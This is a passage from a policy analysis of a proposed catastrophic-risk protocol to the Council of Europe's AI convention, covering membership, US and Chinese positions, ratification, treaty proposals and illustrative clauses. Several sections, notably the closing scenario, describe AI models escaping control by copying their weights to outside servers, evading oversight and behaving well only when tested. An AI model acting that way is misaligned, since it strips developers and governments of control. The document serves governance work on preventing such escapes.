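China took no part in drafting the convention, so it would need an invitation to join, and any Party could veto it. If San Marino, Japan or the United States ratified the convention, any of them could keep China out, because Parties outside Europe have the same veto as those within it.

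Inviting China would become harder as the convention grew, because every Party would have to agree. That would mean five approvals with five Parties, and 21 if all 21 signatories ratified. The EU counts as one Party, but a proposed EU decision published by EU Monitor leaves open the possibility of its 27 member states joining alongside it, each with its own veto.

A government that wanted to refuse China an invitation could point to the preamble, which mentions extending co-operation to "other States that share the same values". China might not want an invitation anyway. Article 5 requires measures to stop AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence, and Chinese leaders have publicly rejected the separation of powers as a model for their country.

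Article 31's unanimity requirement lets the existing Parties keep out a state that wants to join in order to obstruct. This is an advantage for a safety treaty because such a state could block every recommendation if the Conference adopted them by consensus. But the requirement also makes the convention a poor way to reach the country with the most advanced developers outside the United States and Britain.

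### Russia and expelled members

The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, a month before the drafting committee first met. Russia is therefore neither a member nor one of the 11 non-members that may sign. It would need an invitation, and Ukraine could veto that invitation once Ukraine had ratified.

Expulsion from the Council of Europe does not remove a state from the organisation's treaties. Russia, for example, remained a party to the torture convention for more than four years after its expulsion. If a state joins the AI convention as a member of the Council and is later expelled, Article 23(8) allows the Conference to restrict that state's participation in its work. The Conference may do the same to a non-European Party if the Committee of Ministers has cut off relations with that country on similar grounds.

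A state excluded from the Conference's meetings would still owe its duties under the convention. This suits catastrophic risk, because the other Parties would want to hear about an escaped model even from that state. A protocol that created its own governing body would need a similar clause, since Article 23(8) covers only the Conference. The protocol should also keep such a state in any emergency contact network.

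### Where the frontier developers are

The Center for American Progress named eight frontier developers in 2026. The table shows the convention's status in their home countries, based on the Dutch list of 23 October and Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification five days later.

| State or group | Status | Developers named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed September 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft |
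| United Kingdom | Signed September 2024 | Google DeepMind, which has an American parent company |
| China | Needs an invitation | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI |
| Israel | Signed September 2024 | None |
| Canada and Japan | Signed February 2025 | None |
| European Union | Ratified May 2026 | None |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Ratified October 2026 | None |
| 14 other signatories | Signed | None |

Neither of the two signatories that have ratified the convention is home to a developer on the list. The list leaves out smaller companies, such as France's Mistral, but spending is concentrated in the same countries as the listed developers. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, put the four largest American AI companies' planned infrastructure spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

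A company may train its models outside the country where it has its headquarters. If an American developer rented a data centre in Norway, Norway could impose safety duties on the work done there. The developer could then move the work, but that would not be easy because data centres take time to build and need a lot of electricity.

The EU's ratification matters more than it appears to from the table, because the EU applies the convention to companies through its AI Act. The Act covers general-purpose models offered in Europe, even if they were trained in California or Hangzhou. American companies also depend heavily on foreign customers. According to Kratsios, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States.

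### The American position

The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024. Three months later, according to Digital Watch, State Department official Allison Peters called the priorities behind it "bipartisan in nature" and expected them to survive the coming change of government. Those priorities have not survived the change so far.

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation and treaty the United States had joined. After the review, he told government departments in a memorandum of 7 January 2026 to withdraw from 66 bodies (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). These include the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992.

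The AI convention's absence from the list is weak evidence of US support, because the review covered treaties to which the United States was already a party, and the United States has signed but not ratified this one. The memorandum also leaves the review open.

The administration has been blunter about AI. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios told other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios argued that governance should be local, and that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts out developing countries. Kratsios also warned governments against international initiatives that were merely symbolic or amounted to "a sacrifice of national self-determination". Kratsios did not mention the convention, but a protocol that sent foreign inspectors into American laboratories would plainly fit the second description.

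Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that the United States endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration, and takes this as a sign that Washington may support non-binding co-operation while opposing formal global structures. At home, the same administration has set up reviews of frontier models and used export controls to restrict two of them, so its main objection seems to be to foreign supervision. It might eventually accept shared test methods that each country's own institute would apply, though probably not as a treaty obligation.

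### What the US Senate would have to do

The US president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, which is 67 if all 100 vote. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN's disability convention, five votes short of the two-thirds needed. According to globalgovernance.eu, it is difficult to see how the Senate would approve any major new human rights treaty.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a more encouraging precedent. The Senate approved it in 2006, almost five years after the United States signed it. But that treaty gave American investigators practical help abroad, and American law already contained most of what it required. A catastrophic-risk protocol would need to offer comparable benefits. If it followed the model clauses, senators would also have to approve the AI convention.

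U.S. presidents sometimes join agreements without Senate approval when existing law allows the country to comply. The Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013. A future president might do the same with an AI protocol, but only if Congress had already passed a law imposing similar duties on developers.

Article 33 would remove one possible objection by letting a federal state limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its states or provinces, provided the convention still applies to the central government. The central government must then send the remaining provisions to the states or provinces with a favourable opinion. Canada and Switzerland could use this clause too. The clause would probably exempt little frontier development, because central governments can usually regulate companies that trade nationwide.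 The model clauses for additional protocols don't include such an article, so the drafters would have to add one to offer the same flexibility.

The present administration's position may matter less by the time a protocol is ready. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and if a protocol took as long as the convention did, the Committee of Ministers would not adopt it until about 2030. American opposition could still discourage other governments from starting the work, and any president would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify the protocol as a treaty.

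According to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, the United States and its non-European allies pushed during the Convention's negotiation to let each Party choose how to cover private companies. Every Party now has that choice, even if the United States never ratifies. The protocol's drafters should find out what the Senate might accept before weakening the text to suit the United States, because a weaker text would also require less of Britain and Japan.

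### Ratification work in other countries

Britain had not ratified the convention by late October 2026 and had made little visible progress towards doing so. On 29 January, Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told the House of Lords that the convention sought to establish "a clear international baseline". Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records that Lord Clement-Jones quoted her words five days later and asked when the government would ratify. He asked again on 23 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, this time quoting a government statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced".

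The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and can normally ratify it without winning a vote if neither House objects. It is likely to spend longer deciding how to treat private companies, and whether that requires new legislation, than on the parliamentary stage.

The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and signed it the following month. It asked officials to prepare a bill for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament must then consider the bill, and opponents could force a referendum by collecting enough signatures, so ratification before 2028 seems unlikely.

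Canada told the first meeting of CDNET, in April 2026, that it was working to speed up ratification. The Council of Europe's draft report of the meeting records similar efforts by Israel and Moldova, and mentions work on domestic frameworks and policy tools. Canada's general AI bill lapsed in January 2025, about a month before Canada signed the convention, so the country may have to rely on other laws or pass a new one.

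The draft report does not list Japan among the countries that described ratification work. Japan's 2025 AI law relies mainly on co-operation from companies and has no penalties. This approach would fit the convention's option of "other appropriate measures" but not a protocol with mandatory duties. However, Japan has ratified the Budapest Convention's protocol on electronic evidence, so it has shown more willingness than most European governments to ratify a Council of Europe protocol with practical benefits.

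### South Korea and Egypt

The Council of Europe reported in April that South Korea and Egypt, which were not among the states that drafted the convention, had formally asked to become observers at CDNET. Both told the committee about their national AI policies, described the convention as a valuable reference, and stressed the importance of aligning national approaches with international models such as HUDERIA. The draft report records no decision on their requests.

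Observer status would let both states follow discussions and speak, but it would not let them vote or make them eligible to sign. They would still need an invitation under Article 31 to join the convention. But if CDNET drafted the protocol, observers could influence its text. The protocol could also let non-member states that helped draft it join without a unanimous invitation.

South Korea would be the more important addition for frontier AI. It makes much of the advanced memory that AI chips need. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so the country could probably accept a protocol with a similar threshold without rewriting much of its law.

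### Could a protocol admit states outside the convention?

The model clauses would not let a state join the protocol without being a party to the convention, but they are not binding, and other treaties have allowed it. The UN's 1967 refugee protocol is open to states that never joined the 1951 refugee convention. The United States joined the protocol in 1968 and has never joined the convention. The two optional protocols to the Convention on the Rights of the Child that opened in 2000, on child soldiers and on the sale of children, are open to any state that has signed the convention. The United States, which had signed the convention but not ratified it, ratified both protocols in 2002.

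The children's rights protocols are the better precedent, because the United States has signed but not ratified the AI convention, as with the Convention on the Rights of the Child. If a catastrophic-risk protocol were open to signatories, American senators could vote on testing and incident reporting without first approving a broader human rights treaty. Britain, Canada and Japan could also ratify the protocol before deciding how to apply the convention.

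Admitting China would require a rule like the one in the 1967 refugee protocol, which states can join without joining its parent convention. An AI protocol could have its own accession article, such as one letting two-thirds of its parties invite a new state, because the unanimity rule in Article 31 covers only accession to the convention. China could then accept duties to secure model weights and warn other countries if a model escapes, without making the convention's commitments on democratic institutions.

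If states could join the protocol without joining the convention, the protocol would need its own definitions and general duties, since those states would not be bound by the convention's. It would also need its own meeting of parties, because only Parties to the convention belong to the Conference. Human rights groups could reasonably object that a government had gained a respected role in a Council of Europe treaty while refusing the organisation's basic commitments. Member states that shared this objection could try to block the text in the Committee of Ministers.

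A compromise would open the protocol to the convention's signatories from the start and let its parties decide later whether to invite other states. That would serve the United States, which is already a signatory, and postpone the argument about China.

### Should it wait for the frontier states?

Drafters could also prevent a protocol from taking effect until particular states had joined. This would reassure a British developer that its American rivals would face the same rules. Such conditions have a mixed record.

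| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Opened | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other states | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states named in an annex | September 1996 | Not yet |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 states, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 |

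The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 20 months because the three governments whose ratification it required by name already wanted it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also requires ratification by named states, and it is still not in force after 30 years. The United States and China signed it in 1996 but have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The Kyoto Protocol is a closer precedent for an AI protocol because it also supplemented a framework convention. It named no state whose ratification was essential, but large emitters still had great influence. To enter into force, it needed ratification by industrialized countries that together accounted for at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States decided not to ratify, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia, which ratified in November 2004.

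A similar formula for frontier AI would give the United States a veto. Five of the eight developers named by the Center for American Progress are based there. Without American ratification, a protocol could cover at most the other three, so it could not meet any threshold above 37.5%. A threshold based on computing power might have the same effect, and governments would have to agree on how to measure that power.

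Requiring ratification by the United States and China would be worse, because either could delay the protocol indefinitely without losing anything. Given the American position in 2026, such a requirement would probably keep the protocol from entering into force, as a similar one has done with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

It would be better to make only some duties depend on the main frontier states joining. The protocol could take effect after five ratifications, and its members would immediately have to give emergency warnings, report incidents and maintain basic security. These duties are useful even among a few states. A duty to stop training a model at a certain capability level could put those states' companies at a serious disadvantage, so it could wait until the main frontier states had joined.

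### A protocol without the United States and China

The case against going ahead without the United States and China is strong. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so most frontier development would continue under American or Chinese rules. A model that escaped from a laboratory in California could reach servers in Norway just as easily whether or not Norway had joined. If Britain imposed strict limits on training, Google could move more of DeepMind's work to the United States.

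The protocol would also add market pressure, but only from countries outside the EU, because the AI Act already controls access to the EU market. If Britain, Japan, Canada, Switzerland and Norway joined, similar rules would cover another 250 million people beyond the EU's roughly 450 million. An American company would then have more reason to follow one testing procedure for all its models than to prepare separate versions for different markets. It could also delay releasing its products in those countries, especially if the rules were expensive to follow.

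Market rules do not normally cover models that a company keeps for its own use. The protocol's parties could go further by requiring a developer to explain how it supervises its unreleased models before it could sell any model to their citizens. The US government would probably regard this as an attempt to regulate laboratories in the United States, and might respond with tariffs. A requirement to disclose the developer's general safety procedures would be easier to defend than a right to inspect the models.

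Even so, waiting for both countries could delay the protocol for many years. A small group of states could test the incident network, agree on a standard for securing weights and show other governments what the duties cost. A later American administration could then join a working system or copy parts of it into national law.

Britain's participation would matter most in the meantime. It is the only country outside the United States and China where one of the eight developers is based, and its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. If Britain stayed out, the first parties would have little direct access to the models or the people who know how to test them.

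## What has been proposed, and what would a protocol have to say?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a catastrophic-risk protocol to the convention. Two general web searches in late 2026 found none, although they did not cover preprint archives or discussion forums. The closest official text is Resolution 2662 of June 2026, in which the Parliamentary Assembly asked governments to consider a moratorium on "super AI" but did not ask for a protocol. Drafters of a protocol could borrow clauses from proposals for other AI treaties and from a Californian law.

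### Resolution 2662

*Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, mostly concerns disinformation, deepfakes and the power of large technology companies. Only one sentence, in paragraph 13, concerns loss of control. There the Assembly warns that a "super" AI could surpass human abilities, perhaps become conscious, and "escape human control, with disastrous consequences".

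Four of the Assembly's requests bear on a protocol:

- States should reflect on the need to regulate all new AI technologies, including those for national security and defence (paragraph 17.1).
- They should consider "clear red lines" on certain technologies and a moratorium on developing super AI (17.14).
- Council of Europe members should develop shared, closed environments in which to stress-test new technologies (19.3).
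- All states worldwide should consider setting up a multilateral body to oversee AI (20).

These are cautious requests. A government could comply with paragraph 17.14 by briefly considering a moratorium and then rejecting it. The Assembly is much firmer about the existing treaty, which it "urges" states to sign and ratify.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe passed the resolution by 91 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to its *Vote on Resolution*. The Assembly has 306 seats, so fewer than a third of its members voted.

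The committee report behind the resolution, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026), gives the moratorium little support. Bergamini, an Italian parliamentarian, calls rule by a conscious super AI "currently just a hypothesis" and concentrates on the harm that "narrow" AI already does. She classes all current systems as narrow, meaning that they perform specific, limited tasks. That poorly describes models that can write software, answer questions about chemistry and attack computer networks.

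Only three paragraphs of the report deal with controlling super AI. Bergamini suggests nuclear treaties as a possible model and cites two public appeals. The AI Red Lines Initiative of September 2025 urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline they look certain to miss. A statement published in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. In her conclusions, Bergamini mentions the multilateral body but not the red lines or the ban.

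The committee's hearings may partly explain this emphasis. The committee heard from a professor of AI and democracy, a civil-society lawyer, and staff of Palantir, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not from any organisation whose main work is testing frontier models for loss of control.

### The debate and the governments' response

None of the speakers at the morning sitting on 24 June asked for a protocol, according to the record of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026), though the debate continued that afternoon. Regina Bastos of Portugal came closest to the subject when she asked what would become of democracy if AI developed itself "without effective human control". Damien Cottier of Switzerland, speaking for the liberal group, supported the resolution but doubted that a moratorium was the best way to build a European AI industry. Edward Leigh of the United Kingdom thought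 AI was no threat to democracy.

Ivan Račan of Croatia made the most useful criticism for a protocol's drafters. He pointed out that the most advanced AI development is in the United States and China, and that regional treaties have no direct power over foreign companies. Without a way to compel compliance across borders, he said, the report's best accountability measures "risk remaining purely aspirational".

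Račan was also one of five members who signed an amendment asking states to co-ordinate better in implementing the convention (Molina, Kluit and colleagues, 2026). The Assembly added this to the resolution as paragraph 18.4. The signatories asked only for better use of the existing text, though they could have asked for a supplement to the treaty.

Governments do not have to reply formally to the Assembly, because Bergamini's committee proposed only a resolution. The Committee of Ministers replies to the Assembly's recommendations, which are addressed to it. The Council of Europe's own announcement of the vote, *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI* (2026), leaves out super AI, the red lines and the moratorium.

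The Assembly sometimes encourages new treaties. In the same resolution, it welcomed a feasibility study on a possible legal instrument against foreign information manipulation, which an expert committee had presented to ministers in May. Cottier told the Assembly that governments were now proposing to draft a convention on the subject. Supporters of a catastrophic-risk protocol could also ask for a feasibility study first. The study would commit governments to very little, and it would require someone at the Council of Europe to write down what the protocol might contain.

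CDNET's observers could make that request while the committee is still working on its mapping study. The committee admitted 34 organisations as observers in April, according to the Council of Europe, and one of them, The Future Society, helped to organise the red lines appeal.

### Three treaty proposals

Three proposals from outside the Council of Europe are detailed enough to borrow from. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, wrote *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and suggested their own "conditional" treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published *An International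 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | None in the main treaty | Co-operate to share AI's benefits, reduce global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future | A framework convention with more specific protocols |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | A threshold based on computing power | Audits of models, information security and company governance | A network of national AI safety institutes that can pause development |
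| MIRI | Monitoring from 10²² training operations and a ban above 10²⁴ | Stop larger training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence; track AI chips | A coalition led by the United States and China, with its own verification |

Cass-Beggs and colleagues chose the structure the Council of Europe already has, but their framework would be global and cover worldwide risks from the start. The AI convention would need a protocol to cover those risks, and its membership would be much narrower.

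The conditional treaty would be the easiest to adapt. It relies on national institutes, several of which already test frontier models, and it requires development to stop only if an audit finds an unacceptable risk. Governments that disagree about how likely loss of control is could still agree on what should happen if evidence of it appeared. However, most of the institutes have no power to stop private companies, so governments would have to give it to them.

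MIRI's agreement would go much further. A training run on a 10,000-chip cluster that would take 29 days to reach the EU's threshold would reach the agreement's monitoring level in about 42 minutes and its prohibited level in less than three days. Leading developers passed the prohibited level years ago, so the agreement would prevent them from training another model on the scale of those they already sell. MIRI concedes that the political will for this does not exist.

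MIRI's plan also depends on the United States and China, and the convention is unlikely to bind either soon. Its attention to cheating is the most useful thing to borrow. A government that doubts a rival's word will want to check it, and large clusters of specialised chips are easier to find than dangerous software.

### Testing California's definition of catastrophic risk

A protocol would need a definition of catastrophic risk that lawyers could apply. The best-known legal definition is in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which California enacted in September 2025. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

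- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The table applies this definition to some hypothetical cases.

| Case | Does it qualify? | Reason |
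|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people | Yes | It involves a biological weapon and far more than 50 deaths |
| An escaped model disables hospitals for a night and 60 patients die | Yes | The model evaded control |
| The same model causes 60 deaths in separate attacks over a year | Unclear | A court might not treat the attacks as a single incident |
| A model falsifies a national election result, and nobody is hurt | Probably not | There are no deaths or injuries and little property damage |
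| A model copies itself to outside servers and has not yet hurt anyone | Only if mass harm is a foreseeable and material risk | The definition depends on what the model might do next |

SB 53's definition is especially useful for a protocol on loss of control because it lists evasion of control as a separate cause of catastrophe. American companies and officials are also already familiar with it.

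The definition fits the Council of Europe less well. Democracy and the rule of law are central to the convention, but an attack that destroyed a country's ability to hold elections could fall outside it. The property threshold also favours rich countries, since a disaster could flatten a poor region without causing $1 billion of damage. And the law excludes lawful activity by the US federal government, which would be odd in an international treaty.

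Fifty casualties is a low threshold for a catastrophe, closer to a bad train crash than to mass death, though the 39 deaths in *Öneryıldız* would not have met it on their own. A threshold this low would be a poor basis for a permanent ban, but it is defensible as a trigger for testing and reporting, because a model that could kill 51 people by escaping could probably kill many more.

### An illustrative protocol

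The clauses below are an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed them. They are shorter than treaty text would be and leave out the final clauses.

| Clause | Illustrative text | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Each party shall apply this protocol by law to every developer of a covered model, from the start of training and including internal use. Articles 3(1)(b), 3(2) and 3(3) of the convention do not limit these duties. Exceptions for national security must be necessary, proportionate and open to independent review at home. | Article 3 of the convention; the amended Convention 108 |
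| 2. Covered models | A model is covered if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, or if the expert committee lists it because of its capabilities. | The EU's AI Act |
| 3. Catastrophic risk | This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to the prolonged failure of an essential public institution, in one incident or several connected ones. | SB 53 |
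| 4. Before training | The developer shall notify the national authority, estimate what the model may be able to do, and submit a plan to secure its weights and training environment. | The AI Act; Scholefield, Martin and Barten |
| 5. Before internal use | Before giving staff access, and after each significant change, the developer shall test whether the model can copy itself or evade oversight, and limit its access accordingly. | Article 16(2)(g) of the convention; SB 53 |
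| 6. Incidents | Within 24 hours of having reason to suspect that a covered model has evaded control, the developer shall tell the national authority, whether or not anyone is hurt. The authority shall immediately warn every state at risk. | SB 53; Article 35 of the Budapest Convention |
| 7. Stopping | (a) After such an incident, the developer shall suspend the model until the authority accepts that it is contained. (b) If tests show that a model could cause a catastrophe and its safeguards would not hold, the developer shall suspend training and use. | Article 16(4) of the convention; Resolution 2662; Scholefield, Martin and Barten |
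| 8. Expert committee | Independent experts shall maintain an annex of thresholds and tests, and may ask an institute from a second country to repeat a test. | Resolution 2662; the European Pharmacopoeia |

Clause 7(b) would start to apply only once the main frontier states had joined, and the other clauses would apply after five ratifications.

### Scope: depth or breadth?

Clause 1 would remove each state's choice over how to apply the treaty to private companies and end the exemption for research, the gaps that matter most for frontier AI. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe noted in 2024 that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. The clause would keep the exclusion for national defence.

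Governments have already considered and rejected a broad, strict scope. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) describes a trade-off in the negotiations between depth (precise, demanding rules) and breadth (wide participation). The European Commission and many EU countries, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred breadth. They could accept less demanding treaty rules because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. American negotiators wanted flexibility partly because Congress had not settled its own approach and they did not want to get ahead of it.

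A protocol eases this trade-off, because only the states that want stricter rules need to join it. But the states most willing to accept stricter rules may be EU members, which already have them. The clause would add the most in Britain, Japan and Canada, which all pressed for flexibility in the original negotiations.

### The trigger: computing power or capability?

Clause 2 starts from computing power, which a developer can measure before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

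| Threshold | Training operations | Time on the same 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, prohibited | 10²⁴ | 3 days |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| SB 53, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 289 days |

A protocol could use any of these numbers, but the EU's would probably be the easiest to negotiate. Hoxtell reports that Commission officials slowed the talks on the convention until they had a negotiating mandate in November 2022, because the EU was still working on the AI Act and did not want the convention to conflict with it. The Commission would be at least as protective of the Act now that it is in force. Japan or the United States might prefer California's number, which would cover fewer models.

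A threshold based on computing power measures the computation used to train a model rather than the danger it poses. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need less than 4 × 10²³ in three years, which is below even the threshold for MIRI's ban. A company could also stay under a threshold by training a small model to imitate a large one. Clause 2 therefore lets the expert committee list a model based on its capabilities. The operations used in later fine-tuning should also count towards the total, as they do under SB 53.

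For the same reason, the number itself should go in the annex, where it is easier to update. Lord Griffiths, a British member of the Assembly, told the June debate that the UK's Online Safety Act had taken five years, and that the technology had moved on by then.

### Duties before training and before internal use

Clause 4 requires very little before training, since there is no model to test yet. It is mainly meant to ensure that someone outside the company knows about the project and that the training environment is secure before the model can act in it.

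Companies would object that advance notice could reveal their plans to competitors or spies. The concern is serious because a list of every large training run would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. To reduce the risk, national authorities could keep the notices and send the expert committee only a count of projects and a summary of the security problems they had found. Companies that sell in the EU would face little extra exposure, because the EU already requires early notice.

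Clause 5 would settle whether internal use counts as "first use" under Article 16. California's SB 53 is a partial precedent. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries help a regulator follow trends, but a model could be in daily use for weeks before the next one was due. Clause 5 would require a test before internal use begins.

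Developers may try several new versions of a model in a week, and running a full set of tests on each would slow research badly. The phrase "significant change" is meant to prevent that, and the annex could define it, for example as a large increase in training or new access to outside networks. But a company would often be the first to judge whether a change was significant, and it would have a commercial reason to decide it was not.

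A model might also behave well because it recognised that it was being tested. Clause 5 therefore concerns what the model can do, which is somewhat harder to hide than what it tends to do. It also requires the developer to limit the model's access, so that safety does not depend entirely on the test result.

### Reporting an incident

Unlike Article 25(2) of the convention, SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But its definition of an incident leaves a gap, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An escape that harmed nobody would have to qualify on another ground, such as the model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

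Clause 6 would also cover escapes that cause no harm, because the best time to contain a model is before it has hurt anyone. A 15-day delay in the warning would be far too long. If the number of copies doubled every day, a single copy would become two after one day and more than 32,000 after 15. A real model would run out of servers long before it reached 32,000 copies, but an early warning would still help greatly.

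The duty to report incidents could discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer with excellent monitoring would report more incidents than a careless one, and newspapers might treat it as the more dangerous company. The protocol could reduce this effect by exempting prompt reports from penalties and publishing only anonymous totals at first. It should also make poor monitoring a violation in itself. Otherwise a company could avoid the 24-hour deadline by monitoring too little to have reason to suspect an incident.

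### When must a developer stop?

The Assembly's moratorium on super AI would go further than Article 16(4) of the convention, but it needs a definition of super AI. Bergamini describes super AI as able to surpass human abilities and potentially conscious. Consciousness would not work as a legal test, since nobody knows how to measure it and a model could escape without being conscious. "Surpassing human abilities" is too vague, because models already surpass people at many tasks.

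Clause 7 instead applies to a particular model after a particular finding. It also provides a way to resume, by showing that the model is contained or that its safeguards now work. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence also has conditions for lifting its ban, but an authority would struggle to decide whether a scientific consensus was "broad" or public support "strong".

Tests will sometimes be wrong, and when few models are dangerous, most alarms may be false. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 covered models could cause a catastrophe, and that a test detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Suspending every flagged model would stop 9 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, so roughly 85% of the suspensions would be unnecessary. If an institute in another country then retested the suspended models with an equally accurate test whose errors were independent, it would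 clear all but two or three of the safe ones, and probably one of the dangerous ones too.

That example supports a short automatic suspension followed by a second test. The developer could resume only if the second institute can explain the first result. A few weeks' delay is a real but limited drawback. Unlike clause 7(b), clause 7(a) need not take effect only once the main frontier states have joined, because a company that has lost control of a model should suspend it whatever its competitors are doing.

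Cottier's worry about innovation applies less to clause 7 than to a general moratorium, because the clause would not restrict most AI development. Račan's worry about enforcement is stronger, since a national authority can fine a company or cut off its data centre only if the company has assets or operations in that country.

### Who would keep the rules up to date?

Clause 8 would give this job to a committee of experts. In Resolution 2662, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asks for a much larger body, open to all states, that could define a common language, standards and a regulatory framework. The protocol's committee would be a modest version for the states that ratified, and could later hand its tests to a global body if governments created one.

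Parliaments would have reason to dislike letting a committee of unelected experts change the threshold, because the committee could lower it after they had ratified the protocol and bring many more companies under the law. A no-objection procedure would give governments some control. A change might take effect after three months unless a third of the parties objected, and a party that still disagreed could have a year to change its law or leave the protocol. Parliaments would have to act quickly to influence the outcome, though some constitutions might require their approval anyway.

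### The escaped model under the protocol

Suppose Britain and Norway have ratified the protocol, the United States has not, and a British company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The company notifies the British authority before training and submits its security plan. It then tests the model before letting its engineers use it to write software. The test shows that the model can copy its weights to an outside server if it has a password for a cloud computing account.

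Clause 7(b) is not yet in force, so the company can continue. But under clause 5 it must limit the model's access, for example by keeping passwords away from it and blocking connections to outside servers. This is the protocol's best chance of preventing the escape. Under the convention alone, the company might have had no duty to run the test.

Suppose the limits fail. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the model finds a password in an old file and copies itself to rented servers in Norway. The company's monitoring raises an alarm at 9 a.m. The company must suspend the original model and has until 9 a.m. on Sunday to tell the British authority. Britain then warns Norway through the contact network, and a Norwegian official orders the hosting company to isolate the servers. If the company reports within an hour and both governments have staff on duty, Norway could act by Saturday lunchtime.

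By then, one copy has moved to a country outside the protocol. Britain can warn that country and send it the information needed to recognise the model, but nobody there has a duty to respond. The protocol would have reduced the number of copies and helped other governments recognise the model, but recovering the last copy would depend on ordinary diplomacy.

The outcome would be much worse in two cases. If the monitoring missed the copying, as it missed one of Anthropic's incidents in 2026 for seven months, the 24-hour period would not begin and Norway would not be told. The authority could later penalise the company for poor monitoring, but that would not recover the model. If the developer were in California, clauses 4 to 7 would not apply to its internal work. Norway could isolate any servers it found, but it would depend on the company or the US government to warn it.

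## Would a new treaty or another forum do better?

No alternative is better than a protocol in every respect. A stand-alone treaty could cover more, but its drafters would start from nothing. The G20 includes the United States and China but cannot bind them, and the United Nations currently has a mandate only to study and discuss AI.

| | Protocol to the convention | Stand-alone treaty | Manchester Compact | UN work on AI |
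|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to binding effect | Probably 2032 or 2033; perhaps 2030 with strong backing | 2029 at the very fastest; much later with inspectors and all the main powers | None by itself; leaders could agree a political text in November 2027 | None under the current mandate |
| Main AI powers | Britain possible; the United States unlikely for now; China only under a special accession rule | Open to all, if they agree to negotiate | All belong to the G20, but Washington opposes new AI bodies | All are UN members |
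| Fit of mandate | Human rights, without national defence | Whatever the drafters choose | Human control of AI is the central aim | Civilian AI in general |
| Power to verify | Whatever the protocol adds | Whatever the treaty adds | Britain proposes independent checks, but the G20 cannot impose them | None |

### A stand-alone treaty

No government appears to have published a draft treaty on frontier AI. Some think tanks have, and the idea also has support outside them. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former British Cabinet Office minister, called for "a new multi-national treaty" in a letter to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD.

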